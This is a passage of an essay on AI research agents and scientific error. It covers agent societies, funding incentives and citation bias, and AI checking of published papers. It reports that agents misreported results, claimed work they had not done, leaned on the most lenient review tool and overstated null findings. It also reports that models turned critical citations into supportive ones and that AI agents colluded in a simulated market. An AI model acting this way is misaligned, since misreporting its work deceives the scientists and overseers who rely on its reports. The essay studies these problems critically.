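The same agents were less scrupulous about reviews. Their own reviewing step never recommended acceptance, but one outside review tool had approved early drafts. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents gave too much weight to that tool, which was the most lenient, and cited it in their final reports.

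Misreporting was common in the larger sample that Lee and colleagues collected. Of the 135 papers, 90 did not match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. A false claim of completed work always makes a paper look better, but a wrong number can make it look better or worse. Careless errors should do each about equally often, so counting how many of the wrong numbers made the result look better would help to separate something like ambition from carelessness.

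### A society of 936 agents

The largest record of agents doing research together comes from alphaXiv, a platform where scientists discuss preprints. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and wrote 936 studies. The results appeared in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, which *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) attributes to Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that people supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, and that about two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

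Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. Times Higher Education quotes one agent that began its message with "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE", and adds that agents acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. This rate of self-correction is hard to judge without knowing how many of the other 42 agents had something to correct. People had set the budgets, so an agent apparently lost nothing by withdrawing a claim.

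Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, without knowing which were which. The scores, out of 10, come from *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Criterion | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
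| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead in the first two rows may partly reflect style, since AI judges might favour AI writers' careful phrasing. In a passage of the preprint that Times Higher Education quotes, Schmidgall and his co-authors also caution that when evaluation relied on the text alone, agents "frequently overstated null findings" and overlooked errors in experimental code.

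Overstating a null finding means claiming that an effect does not exist when the experiment only failed to detect it. An ambitious human scientist would normally exaggerate in the other direction, because journals prefer positive results. These agents worked in a community that valued negative results as much as positive ones, so they too may have exaggerated results that their community valued. Or they may just have reasoned badly about statistics.

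Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, says that testing important review comments against the code and data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. A reviewer had already raised an important point in each case, so half is not the error rate for all 936 studies. Soha also reports that the AI agents preferred to cite work from their own group. That looks like the favouritism of human schools of thought, although agents in the same group probably also worked on related topics.

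In the final week, one laboratory launched the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Publishing in journals is one of the main ways human scientists gain prestige. A week was too short to learn whether agents would start writing papers to suit the new journal.

### Competing for computing time in Research City

Asaria and colleagues have built Research City, a society in which agents do have something to lose. Its only scarce resource is computing time, priced in dollars. A human mayor issues a call for proposals with a topic, budget and time horizon, and chooses which laboratories receive it. Each principal investigator, an agent with a lasting identity and memory, then writes a proposal or declines and explains why. Three AI judges independently score every proposal, one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth its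 cost, and one on whether it is worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants, and unspent money goes back into the pool.

Some of the investigators are sceptics, who propose studies to replicate or refute the city's results. They compete for grants like everyone else, but never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. The city also records their negative results as contributions. This removes two reasons human scientists avoid replications, since a sceptic has no colleague to offend and gets credit whatever the outcome.

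The laboratories have filed about 150 proposals so far, and a few dozen of them became projects. One laboratory reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computation, but the laboratories that tested the underlying claim do not all agree on it. No outside researchers have reviewed the papers yet.

Asaria and colleagues expect a Matthew effect as soon as reputation affects funding. Merton used this name for the tendency of recognised scientists to gain still more recognition. In a simple example, two equally good laboratories start with one success each and compete for ten grants, one at a time, and each grant produces one more success. If a laboratory's chance of winning equals its share of all successes so far, there is a 55% chance that one laboratory wins at least eight of the ten grants. That chance falls to 28% if a coin toss decides about half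 the grants and reputation decides the rest, and to 11% if a coin toss decides every grant.

Their proposed remedy is a lottery among the proposals near the funding line. It would probably do less than the coin tosses in the example, because a famous laboratory's reputation could put its proposals well above that line. They have not settled how wide the lottery band should be, how much of a laboratory's reputation the judges should see, or whether a well-executed negative result counts as a success. I expect the last question to matter a great deal. A laboratory already loses no computing time for a negative result, but if the result doesn't count as a success, a laboratory that needs a good record to win its next grant does best to avoid risky tests.

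An agent could respond to this incentive without caring about itself. Computing time is useful for almost any research aim, so even an agent trained only to finish its projects would have a reason to protect the reputation that gets it computing time. However, behaviour that looks like misconduct may be a mistake. One agent in Research City listed the jobs running on the shared system, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results.

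### Famous names

Language models learn from text in which people treat famous universities and prizes as signs of quality. Human referees also judge papers partly by their authors' prestige. In a 2022 study, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent one finance paper to several hundred referees under different names. About 65% recommended rejection when they saw only the name of a little-known author, 48% when they saw no name, and 23% when they saw the name of a Nobel laureate.

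*Prestige over merit* (2025) ran a similar audit on language models by attaching different authors and institutions to the same manuscripts. The models rejected manuscripts more often when the listed institution was less prestigious. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites several other recent studies in which AI reviewers favoured elite affiliations, prominent authors and seniority. Most of this evidence comes from simulated reviewing, and the strength of the bias among human referees varies by field and method, so these findings don't establish that AI reviewers are worse than people.

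An author's prestige can be a reasonable clue to a paper's quality when the paper is hard to judge. Relying on it does the most harm when a famous author is wrong, which is the case that matters when a field needs to abandon a flawed paradigm.

Hiding authors' names from reviewers helps reduce prestige bias. *Prestige over merit* notes that in a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, double-blind review lowered acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. An operator can hide names from an AI reviewer more reliably than a journal can hide them from a specialist who has already heard the author present the work. But a model may recognise a paper from its training data, and removing the author's name does not reduce deference to a famous theory.

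### The people and firms behind the agents

Firms that build research agents gain from announcing discoveries. In 2025, at least three organisations publicised their first AI-generated scientific results, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). One of them, FutureHouse, launched a commercial spin-off that November. Another, the Autoscience Institute, had three of four papers by its agent Carl accepted at a conference, with varying amounts of human help. A firm that wants results like these has a reason to run its agent many times and announce the run that worked.

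Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, was fairly open about how one of the system's papers passed peer review. Yamada and colleagues disclosed that they had picked the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three papers to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One qualified for acceptance, and they withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. They say they chose papers for relevance, working code and correct formatting. The successful paper reported a negative result, which the workshop had asked for, so this is a small sign that agents will supply whatever the venue rewards.

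The pressure on academics to publish predates AI agents. Schmidgall told *Science* that current systems come with warnings that people must supervise every stage, but as NDTV points out, researchers under this pressure may not check every step. They have little reason to open the logs when an agent produces a clean, positive result, so they can publish a selectively reported finding without intending to.

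### Incentives that an operator can edit

An optimist could reply that operators set most of these incentives and can vary them in the kind of controlled experiment that Djajadikerta proposed. A university, by contrast, cannot rerun twenty years of appointments with the candidates' names removed to measure how much prestige distorted them. Asaria and colleagues hope to use Research City for such experiments, for example to test whether short funding horizons favour incremental work.

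Changing the rules may also work better than instructing agents to behave well. Asaria and colleagues cite a simulated-market experiment in which enforced rules cut severe collusion among AI agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. Designers have begun to try new rules for publishing too. Torres describes MoltJournal, a preprint server by Petter Törnberg where agents earn the right to publish only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate.

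I find this argument convincing for some of the incentives and weak for others. Developers could stop Agent Laboratory from choosing runs by test score by hiding the scores from that step, and hiding authors' names is about as easy. Deference that a model absorbed from millions of documents is harder to remove, since it would take more training and might come back in another form. The operator's interests are the hardest to change, because the person who controls the setting may gain from leaving it alone. For example, if a firm hides the test scores and its agent's published results get worse, it will be tempted to show the scores again.

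Designers can change these incentives, but that is not evidence that they do. Luo and colleagues could repeat their experiment on the latest versions of both systems, where reversing the test scores should no longer make any difference. Research City could publish how much computing time its most successful laboratories receive with and without the lottery. Developers who train models on review scores could test their grader with pairs of papers that differ only in whether the result is positive or whether the author is famous, and publish the difference in scores. Firms could report how many attempts each discovery they announce took. The most convincing evidence would be a developer changing one of these incentives and keeping the change even after fewer of its agents' papers were accepted.

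## Whether AI systems inherit errors from the literature

An AI research agent with no career to protect and well-designed incentives could still repeat a discredited claim because it learned the claim from published papers. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. If scientists believed a claim for twenty years before it failed to replicate, most of the text about it presents it as true. Much of the later text does too, since most papers that cite the original finding don't mention the failed replication.

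### Why counting documents is not enough

How often a model mentions that a finding failed to replicate can depend on which part of its training data a request draws on. Suppose 5,000 documents in the training data mention a psychology finding, and 60 of them report that it failed to replicate. A model that wrote about the finding in the same proportions would mention the failure 1.2% of the time. But if a user asks whether the finding replicates, only 80 of the documents discuss that question, and 60 of those report a failure. A model that drew on those 80 in proportion would report a failure in 75% of its answers.

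Frequency is a poor guide for other reasons too. Most of the 5,000 documents repeat the result of one experiment, and a model may have learned from other cases that a large replication is stronger evidence than a textbook paragraph. Developers also train models further on examples of good answers, which can teach them a correction that is rare in the original training text.

An AI agent may answer correctly when asked about a failed finding, yet cite the same finding as established when writing an introduction, because nothing in that task prompts it to consider whether the finding held up.

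An agent with a search tool doesn't have to rely on memory, but the tool's ranking can bring the imbalance back. Suppose the tool ranks papers by citations, and the original study has 3,000 while the replication has 90. If 40 papers on the topic have more than 90 citations and the agent reads only the first 20 results, it won't read the replication.

### Retracted papers

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, and all had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so this was close to a best case for the models. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

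The models had learned something about retractions. All three flagged the same 14 papers as retracted, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. For 34,070 comparison papers still in good standing, only about 0.1% of the models' usable answers wrongly reported a retraction.

Many of the wrong answers included the explanation that the abstract did not mention a retraction. This suggests that the models were searching the supplied text instead of recalling what they had learned, so a different prompt might have produced better answers. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the reasons it gave for the retraction were often wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but the journal's notice said the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

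A model that recalls this few retractions is not much use for screening references. Suppose an agent's library holds 10,000 papers, 20 of them retracted. A model that catches 18% of retractions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other papers would flag about 14 papers. Only about four of those would be retracted, and the model would miss the other 16 retracted papers.

The models did no better at judging papers by reading them. Thelwall used them to check whether articles in eight journals contained clear errors of method. GPT OSS flagged 58% to 95% of each journal's articles, and Gemma flagged 97% to 100%, which is too many to help a user decide which findings to drop. He checked some of the claimed errors by hand and found several of the claims wrong or trivial.

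The study tested three open models without internet access, all well behind the leading systems of late 2026. The largest and newest of them did only slightly better than the others, so size alone may not solve the problem. Search could solve it, because a retraction notice is easy to find, but the study does not show how often models with search would look for one without being told to.

### Failed replications

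A failed replication is harder to look up than a retraction because the journal usually adds no notice to the original paper. No one appears to have published a test in which models are asked directly which findings have failed to replicate.

The closest evidence comes from studies that replace human participants with a language model, which might reproduce a false finding because it was in its training data. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found little sign of this. Simulated participants rarely reproduced findings that had failed to replicate with people, though they reproduced some that had replicated. GPT-4o did not perform substantially better than smaller open models.

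This is mildly reassuring, but a simulation that seldom shows any effect would seldom confirm a false one. The result also doesn't show what a model would write about those findings in a literature review.

### A preference for famous papers

Several teams have tested which papers language models cite. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from the introductions of 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest references from memory. About 64% of the suggested papers existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The bias toward highly cited papers remained after the team controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

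Some of the same researchers then ran a much larger test across the sciences and humanities in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o suggest about 275,000 references for 10,000 papers, and about 43% matched a real publication. Of those, about 90% were in the top 10% most cited for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the human references.

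The references a model suggests may be highly cited partly because it is more likely to get the details of a well-known paper right. Algaba and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most-cited human references for each paper, and the citation gap remained. Still, an agent that looks papers up relies less on memory, so tests without search probably overstate the problem for current agents.

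Newer models still favour highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found that their confirmed references had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, while the medians for the four fields it covered were between 50 and 100. The preference was strongest in GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano and weakest in the two models that invented the most references. Comparing the models' references with the field medians exaggerates how much models differ from people, because people also favour famous papers.

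A preference for famous papers can lead AI systems to inherit errors, because refutations are usually less famous than the papers they refute, as the comments in the *American Economic Review* were.

### Turning criticism into support

An agent can also cite the right paper but misreport whether it agrees with that paper. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed about 64,000 sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers published in 2025. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were given the sentences before and after each gap and wrote a replacement with their own citations. Another model then classified every sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

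| | Human authors | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting citations | 19% | 11–17% |
| Supporting citations | 21% | 20–41% |
| Citations to the authors themselves or direct collaborators | 7–10% | 0.5–1.6% |

The models replaced critical human sentences with supportive ones 12.5% to 31% of the time, but replaced supportive sentences with critical ones only 4% to 8% of the time. Some loss of criticism was inevitable, because the models had not seen the experiments that led the human writers to disagree with earlier work. But a writer without that information should write a neutral sentence, so the missing information does not explain why so many replacements were supportive. Liu and colleagues suggest that models' general tendency to please may be one cause.

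For critical citations, people tended to choose recent, less-cited papers, while the models chose work 1.6 to 3.3 years older. This is partly because the models could not have known the newest papers, but the pattern persisted among earlier works that every model could have learned about.

Liu and colleagues found that live web access did not fix the tone of GPT-5.1's citations, which stayed about as supportive as before. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by HuiMing Fan and colleagues as evidence that search agents rely on what they learned in training even when they can look things up.

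The last row of the table is more encouraging. Scientists cite themselves and their collaborators most when they want support, but the models hardly did this. That removes one form of favouritism, though it could return if agents have colleagues, as they did in alphaXiv's society.

### Scientists who use AI tools

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied how AI affects the range of topics scientists investigate. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified about 311,000, or 0.75%.

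Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead a research project, compared with 8.7 for the others.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used software that converts each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a sample of n papers at points p₁ to pₙ, they calculated

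knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where c is the average of the points. The extent is therefore the distance from the centre of the sample to its most unusual paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and AI papers covered less ground in more than 70% of some 200 subfields. The figure is a distance, so it doesn't mean that scientists dropped 4.63% of their topics.

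Papers that built on the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Scientists built on the same popular results but paid less attention to each other's work, which could make it easier for them to share an error without noticing.

Hao and colleagues mainly attribute the narrowing to AI methods' need for data, which leads scientists who use them to move to subjects where data are plentiful. The way the study measures similarity could also explain it, because the software will rate two abstracts as more alike if both mention neural networks, even if one concerns earthquakes and the other tumours. The study cannot establish that AI caused the narrowing, and it misses scientists who used AI without mentioning it. One of its own results is evidence against narrowing, because an AI paper and the later papers citing it covered 3.46% more ground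 than the equivalent group for a non-AI paper.

The study provides little evidence about autonomous agents. Most of the AI in it is older machine learning, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, which researchers applied to questions they had chosen. Extra papers and citations helped their careers, which gave them a reason to stay with topics that already had data. An agent has no career incentive of its own, but using an existing dataset is still easier for it than collecting a new one.

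AI can widen a field when it supplies missing data. In July 2021, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 program gave biologists access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. They saw no similar shift in early drug development. The rise in basic research fits the explanation that scientists work where data are available.

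### What an agent that reads everything could do

The tests of memory and tone mostly show how models behave when nobody asks them to be careful. An agent can read every paper that cites a finding, including rarely cited ones, and its operator can instruct it to give a large replication more weight than a hundred passing mentions.

Databases make it easier for an AI agent to check whether a finding has replicated. FORRT, which catalogues replications, has a public page for each study. The page for *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, which tested whether language models can reason about people's beliefs, lists one replication and records it as failed. The agent would still have to read the replication paper to learn that the tasks had been changed slightly and that the results then reversed. That reversal challenges the interpretation of the original result more than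 whether it occurred.

Anchoring on a finding like this is fairly easy to correct, because a refutation exists and a search can find it. The operator has to require the agent to check for refutations, and has to design the search so that it doesn't rank results only by citations. The tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that merely giving an agent search is not enough.

### When nobody has written the refutation

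If nobody has tested a shared assumption, an agent can't find out that it is wrong by reading the literature more carefully, so it needs new evidence. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a system that can collect new evidence. Its agents started with simplified versions of four published theories about why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. The agents then proposed new theories, designed experiments for which the theories predicted different results, recruited participants online and analysed the answers. Collecting the data for each experiment took less than an hour.

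In three independent runs with human participants, the agents found theories that fitted the data better than all four published ones, though only slightly better in the third run. On the combined data, the best new theory explained about 83% of the explainable variation, compared with about 70% for the best published one.

Prystawski and colleagues also tested whether the agents could find rules that no psychologist would expect, using simulated participants who, for example, judged a sequence more random the longer its runs of heads or tails. The agents recovered these odd rules at least as accurately as they recovered the published theories, perhaps because the odd rules were simpler. The agents followed the data even when it conflicted with what they had learned about human psychology.

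But humans had chosen the question, the type of experiment and the form a theory could take. The best new theory also closely resembled a published one. In both, people compare a sequence with their mental picture of a typical random sequence, but the new one is more flexible about how much a deviation matters. The agents improved a theory within a paradigm, using a test that was informative and easy to run.

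Most flawed paradigms are harder to test than judgements about coin flips. An AI agent that had read everything about ulcers in 1980 might have noticed the conflicting reports about stomach bacteria and suggested investigating them again, but somebody would still have had to take samples from patients.

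## Whether cheap AI checking changes what a field believes

Before a field stops relying on a mistaken claim, somebody has to find the error, other researchers have to believe that it is real, the people who use the claim have to hear about it, and they have to change what they do. Suppose these four steps take four, one, two and three years. Even if AI made the first step instant, the delay would only fall from ten years to six. The delay would fall by less if researchers faced so many alleged errors that they took longer to decide which ones to believe.

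### Finding errors

Roger Pielke, a political scientist who writes about science policy, argues that the cost of checking published research has collapsed. He says a well-written paper already works as a detailed prompt, because an AI system can turn its methods into code, fetch the data, rebuild the figures and compare the numbers. In 2026 he used AI to check a 1999 paper he had co-written, which linked US hurricane damage to the El Niño cycle. The result held up, and the same pattern appeared in the 28 hurricane seasons since. As a co-author, though, he was unusually well placed to resolve anything unclear in the methods.

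Some checks need only a short program. The chemist Mathias Christmann used language models to help write a script that examined more than 3,000 papers from the journal *Organic Letters*. Only 40% had error-free mass measurements, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* (2025). A script applies the same rule to every paper, so anyone who doubts an alleged error can redo the arithmetic.

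AI can also expose errors by accident. Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist in Hangzhou, was using a model to predict boiling points, and its results kept differing from those in a reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong until he read the original literature. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the errors were in the database, and that modern reference works also contained inaccurate measurements from century-old studies.

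Qu, Kearsley and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Graph Convolutional Neural Network Applied to the Prediction of Normal Boiling Point*, that their model identified errors in its own input data. Chemical Processing's *Plant InSites* reports that three major references disagree about the boiling points of more than half of 73 common chemicals. A model can flag a suspicious value, but somebody still has to work out which value is right and get the references corrected.

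*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count of errors in machine learning papers. The researchers had GPT-5 search 2,500 papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text. The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices can't fully explain the increase, because the number also rose in the first ten pages.

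Bianchi and his co-authors reviewed 316 of the checker's flags and confirmed 263 as real mistakes, so about one in six was a false alarm. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker caught 60%. If both rates held for NeurIPS papers from 2025, the average paper would contain about eight mistakes (5.9 flags per paper × 0.83 confirmed / 0.60 caught).

Most of the mistakes were minor, and correcting a mistyped formula rarely changes what anyone believes. But the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 31% of the NeurIPS papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested earlier models on 91 errors serious enough to have led to corrections or retractions, and no model scored above about 21%. Current models are much stronger, so that figure is probably out of date.

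A checker that only reads papers also cannot detect a fluke, such as an ego depletion result that disappears with new volunteers.

### Why a failed reproduction is weak evidence

Agents can go further and rerun the experiments. SAI Labs had them do this for 168 papers chosen for talks at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of these, 92 had at least five testable claims. Qazinform reports that the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of the 92, and over 80% of the claims in eight.

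Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised a larger effort that summer. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 of the conference's papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. An automated judge found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%.

These figures are not error rates, because some papers lacked the code or data an agent would need and many of the tests were small. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, far too little to retrain a large model. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so some verdicts must have depended on how a team ran its test. In one case, the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong because the reproduction had compared running times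 in different units.

In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) measured how often a failed check gives a paper's authors something to fix. Their agents checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X conference. Each paper's authors had first stated in a checklist which results their code should reproduce, how closely, and what might prevent it.

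Of the 133 checks, 85 failed, but only 17 of those failures justified asking the authors to clarify or repair anything. Three of the 48 successful checks also justified a request. A check can fail, for example, because the experiment takes too long to rerun or uses private data. Treating every failure as an error would therefore have been wrong in most cases, although a result that nobody can rerun remains unverified.

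### Twelve answers from one dataset

Even when the data are available, a checker can get a different number without anyone having made a mistake. In 2022 Hans-Walter Rix and colleagues estimated that a population of old stars spreads about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or roughly 8,800 light years, around the centre of the Milky Way. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce that estimate.

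The agents confirmed the paper's main qualitative result every time, but they could not match its numbers. Wang and colleagues identified three choices that the description of the method did not settle:

- which stars to include (three options)
- whether to leave out the region near the plane of the galaxy (two options)
- whether to correct a small known bias in the satellite's distance measurements (two options)

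They ran all twelve combinations without using the published value as a target. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one came close to the published 2.70. An agent that tried one of the other eleven and reported the mismatch as an error would have accused the astronomers unfairly.

The twelve analyses were not equally defensible, though. Rix and his co-authors had stated the correction for the bias in their paper, but half of the combinations left it out. The agents had read the number without realising it mattered for this calculation, so part of the spread came from poor reading. Wang and colleagues left the models' names blank in their preprint, so it is hard to judge whether better models would have noticed.

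Of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* examined in a separate audit, 11 left open at least one choice that an agent would need to make. This weakens Pielke's comparison of a paper to a prompt, though he accepts that some papers are too vague to replicate and thinks that discovering this is useful too.

Someone who wants a particular answer can exploit these choices. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026), one agent was told to find a link between vitamin D and depression in an American health survey, and another was told to find none. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first found that people with 10 nanomoles more vitamin D per litre of blood scored 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). The second found no association.

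The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had chosen an analysis too imprecise to detect the link, so its result doesn't show that there isn't one. A reader who saw only the two conclusions would think one refuted the other.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman

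The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have published influential estimates of how much income and wealth the richest Americans hold, and used them to argue for a wealth tax. In autumn 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen publicised an audit of 138 of their papers by one or more anonymous people using AI tools. Pielke reports that the auditors listed 147 serious problems, 53 of them major defects and 94 major contested choices. They concluded that no problem overturned a paper's core result. The direction of the main findings generally held up, but the headline magnitudes often did not.

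Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and noted that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a tax on billionaires.

His suspicion is understandable. The vitamin D experiment shows how easily a person with a motive can get the answer they want, and other economists can't rerun the auditors' work because the findings were posted without the code or data. But the auditors' motives don't determine whether they were right. If one of the 53 alleged defects is a wrong formula, economists can confirm it regardless of who found it or when they published it.

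The 94 contested choices make up almost two thirds of the total, and more checking would not settle most of them. Much income and wealth never appears on a tax return, and economists have argued for years about how to estimate it. An agent can calculate how much each assumption changes the result, but it cannot show which assumption is correct without better data. This part of the dispute therefore comes from weak tests and would exist without AI.

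Pielke says he has no side in the dispute, but he has an interest in how readers treat AI-assisted criticism. He was about to publish his own replication, which he says finds major errors in two influential papers on climate economics. He also says replicators should open their work to the same scrutiny as the original authors.

### More results than people can review

Unchecked work can pile up quickly when agents do research. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran agents on optimization theory and physical science, and within a few weeks, for $800 a month in subscriptions, the agents produced material for 45 papers and eight programmes of laboratory experiments. At three working days each, which is short for a careful review, one person would need about 160 working days to check all 53 items. If the agents took four weeks, eight full-time reviewers would barely keep up.

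AI can do some of the reviewing. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe three levels of trust: mechanical checks such as a computer-verified proof, judgement by agents, and judgement by people. Agents found every error the two researchers know of in their material before any person had looked at it. In one case, the agents had claimed verified lower bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. In a later audit, agents found that the verification program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, the number fell to 203.

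Pielke cites a working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington that compared AI reviews with reviews by paid human experts. An AI judge preferred the AI review in all 134 comparisons, perhaps because it shares the AI reviewer's taste. But former journal editors, who did not know which review was which, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 comparisons.

A thousand AI reviews may all catch the same mistakes, even if each review is good. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that a panel of nine AI judges can provide about as much information as two independent votes. They suggest that experts check a random sample of what agents have accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the check whenever the models change.

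Sampling saves time only when there are many papers to check. If experts examined a sample of 60 papers and found no serious error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the papers had one. At three days per paper, this would take 180 days, longer than reviewing all 53 items above. For a set of 5,000 papers, the sample would still take 180 days, while reviewing every paper would take 15,000. But readers would not know which papers were wrong, so a scientist about to spend three years building on one of them would have to check it herself.

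### Checking before anyone relies on the result

Correcting an error before publication avoids much of the delay, because readers don't have to unlearn it. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had found errors in their manuscripts, according to Qazinform. These are self-reports, so they don't show how many of the errors were real or important.

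STAI-X went further by barring papers with unresolved issues from its proceedings. Human reviewers approved 20 of the issues that the agents raised, in ten papers, and authors responded with new code, missing materials or explanations. The agents checked the responses, and the reviewers closed all 20 issues, though some results remained only partly verified. Dong and colleagues report that another conference, MLSys 2026, also had agents check papers and then the authors' repairs.

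When publication is at stake, authors have a strong reason to respond, but also a reason to write whatever satisfies the checker. Some of the judgements made by Dong and colleagues' agent changed when they reran it with blank checklists, so authors' declarations do influence the outcome. Dong and colleagues also cite a test of an AI assistant for the NeurIPS checklist, in which rewritten explanations received better evaluations although the manuscripts had not changed.

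Fa and Culjak propose a tougher approach for journals. Authors would submit an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would use an AI agent to try to refute the paper's main claim. This would expose results that depend on one convenient choice in the analysis. But almost any paper would fail if reviewers could keep trying until they succeeded, so a journal would have to decide in advance which attempts count.

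### Which gatekeepers remain

People still control most of what happens after an agent reports an error. Authors decide whether to admit it, editors and conference organisers decide whether a correction appears beside the paper, and funders decide whether the work continues. Pielke points out that a critic can now bypass the editors by posting a replication online. The audit of Saez and Zucman reached a large audience that way. But people who later read the original paper won't necessarily see a correction that spread on social media.

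For claims that an agent can check from the text, code and data, the gatekeepers are probably now the main source of delay. An agent can find a wrong formula in minutes, while the author may never reply. The earlier evidence on citations suggests that the steps after checking were slow even when large teams of scientists had done the checking, and cheaper checking doesn't by itself speed up those steps. For claims that need new patients, volunteers or instruments, collecting the evidence can still take longer than the gatekeepers do.

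Some of the gatekeepers' slowness is worth keeping. If one accusation in six is false, an editor who published all of them automatically would cast doubt on many sound papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that an agent, unlike a human reviewer, has no reputation to lose by accepting flawed work, and they think a person or institution should remain responsible for acting on a review. That responsibility means little if people approve more than they read, which Gusev and Bernal Neira also expect to happen if careers come to depend on how much people review.

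Researchers could measure how much delay the gatekeepers cause by tracking errors that people have already confirmed. Bianchi and his co-authors list 263. For half the affected papers, researchers could notify only the authors, and for the other half, both the authors and the venue. They could then count how many corrections appear within a year. If few appeared in either group, a better error detector would do little to speed up correction in machine learning.
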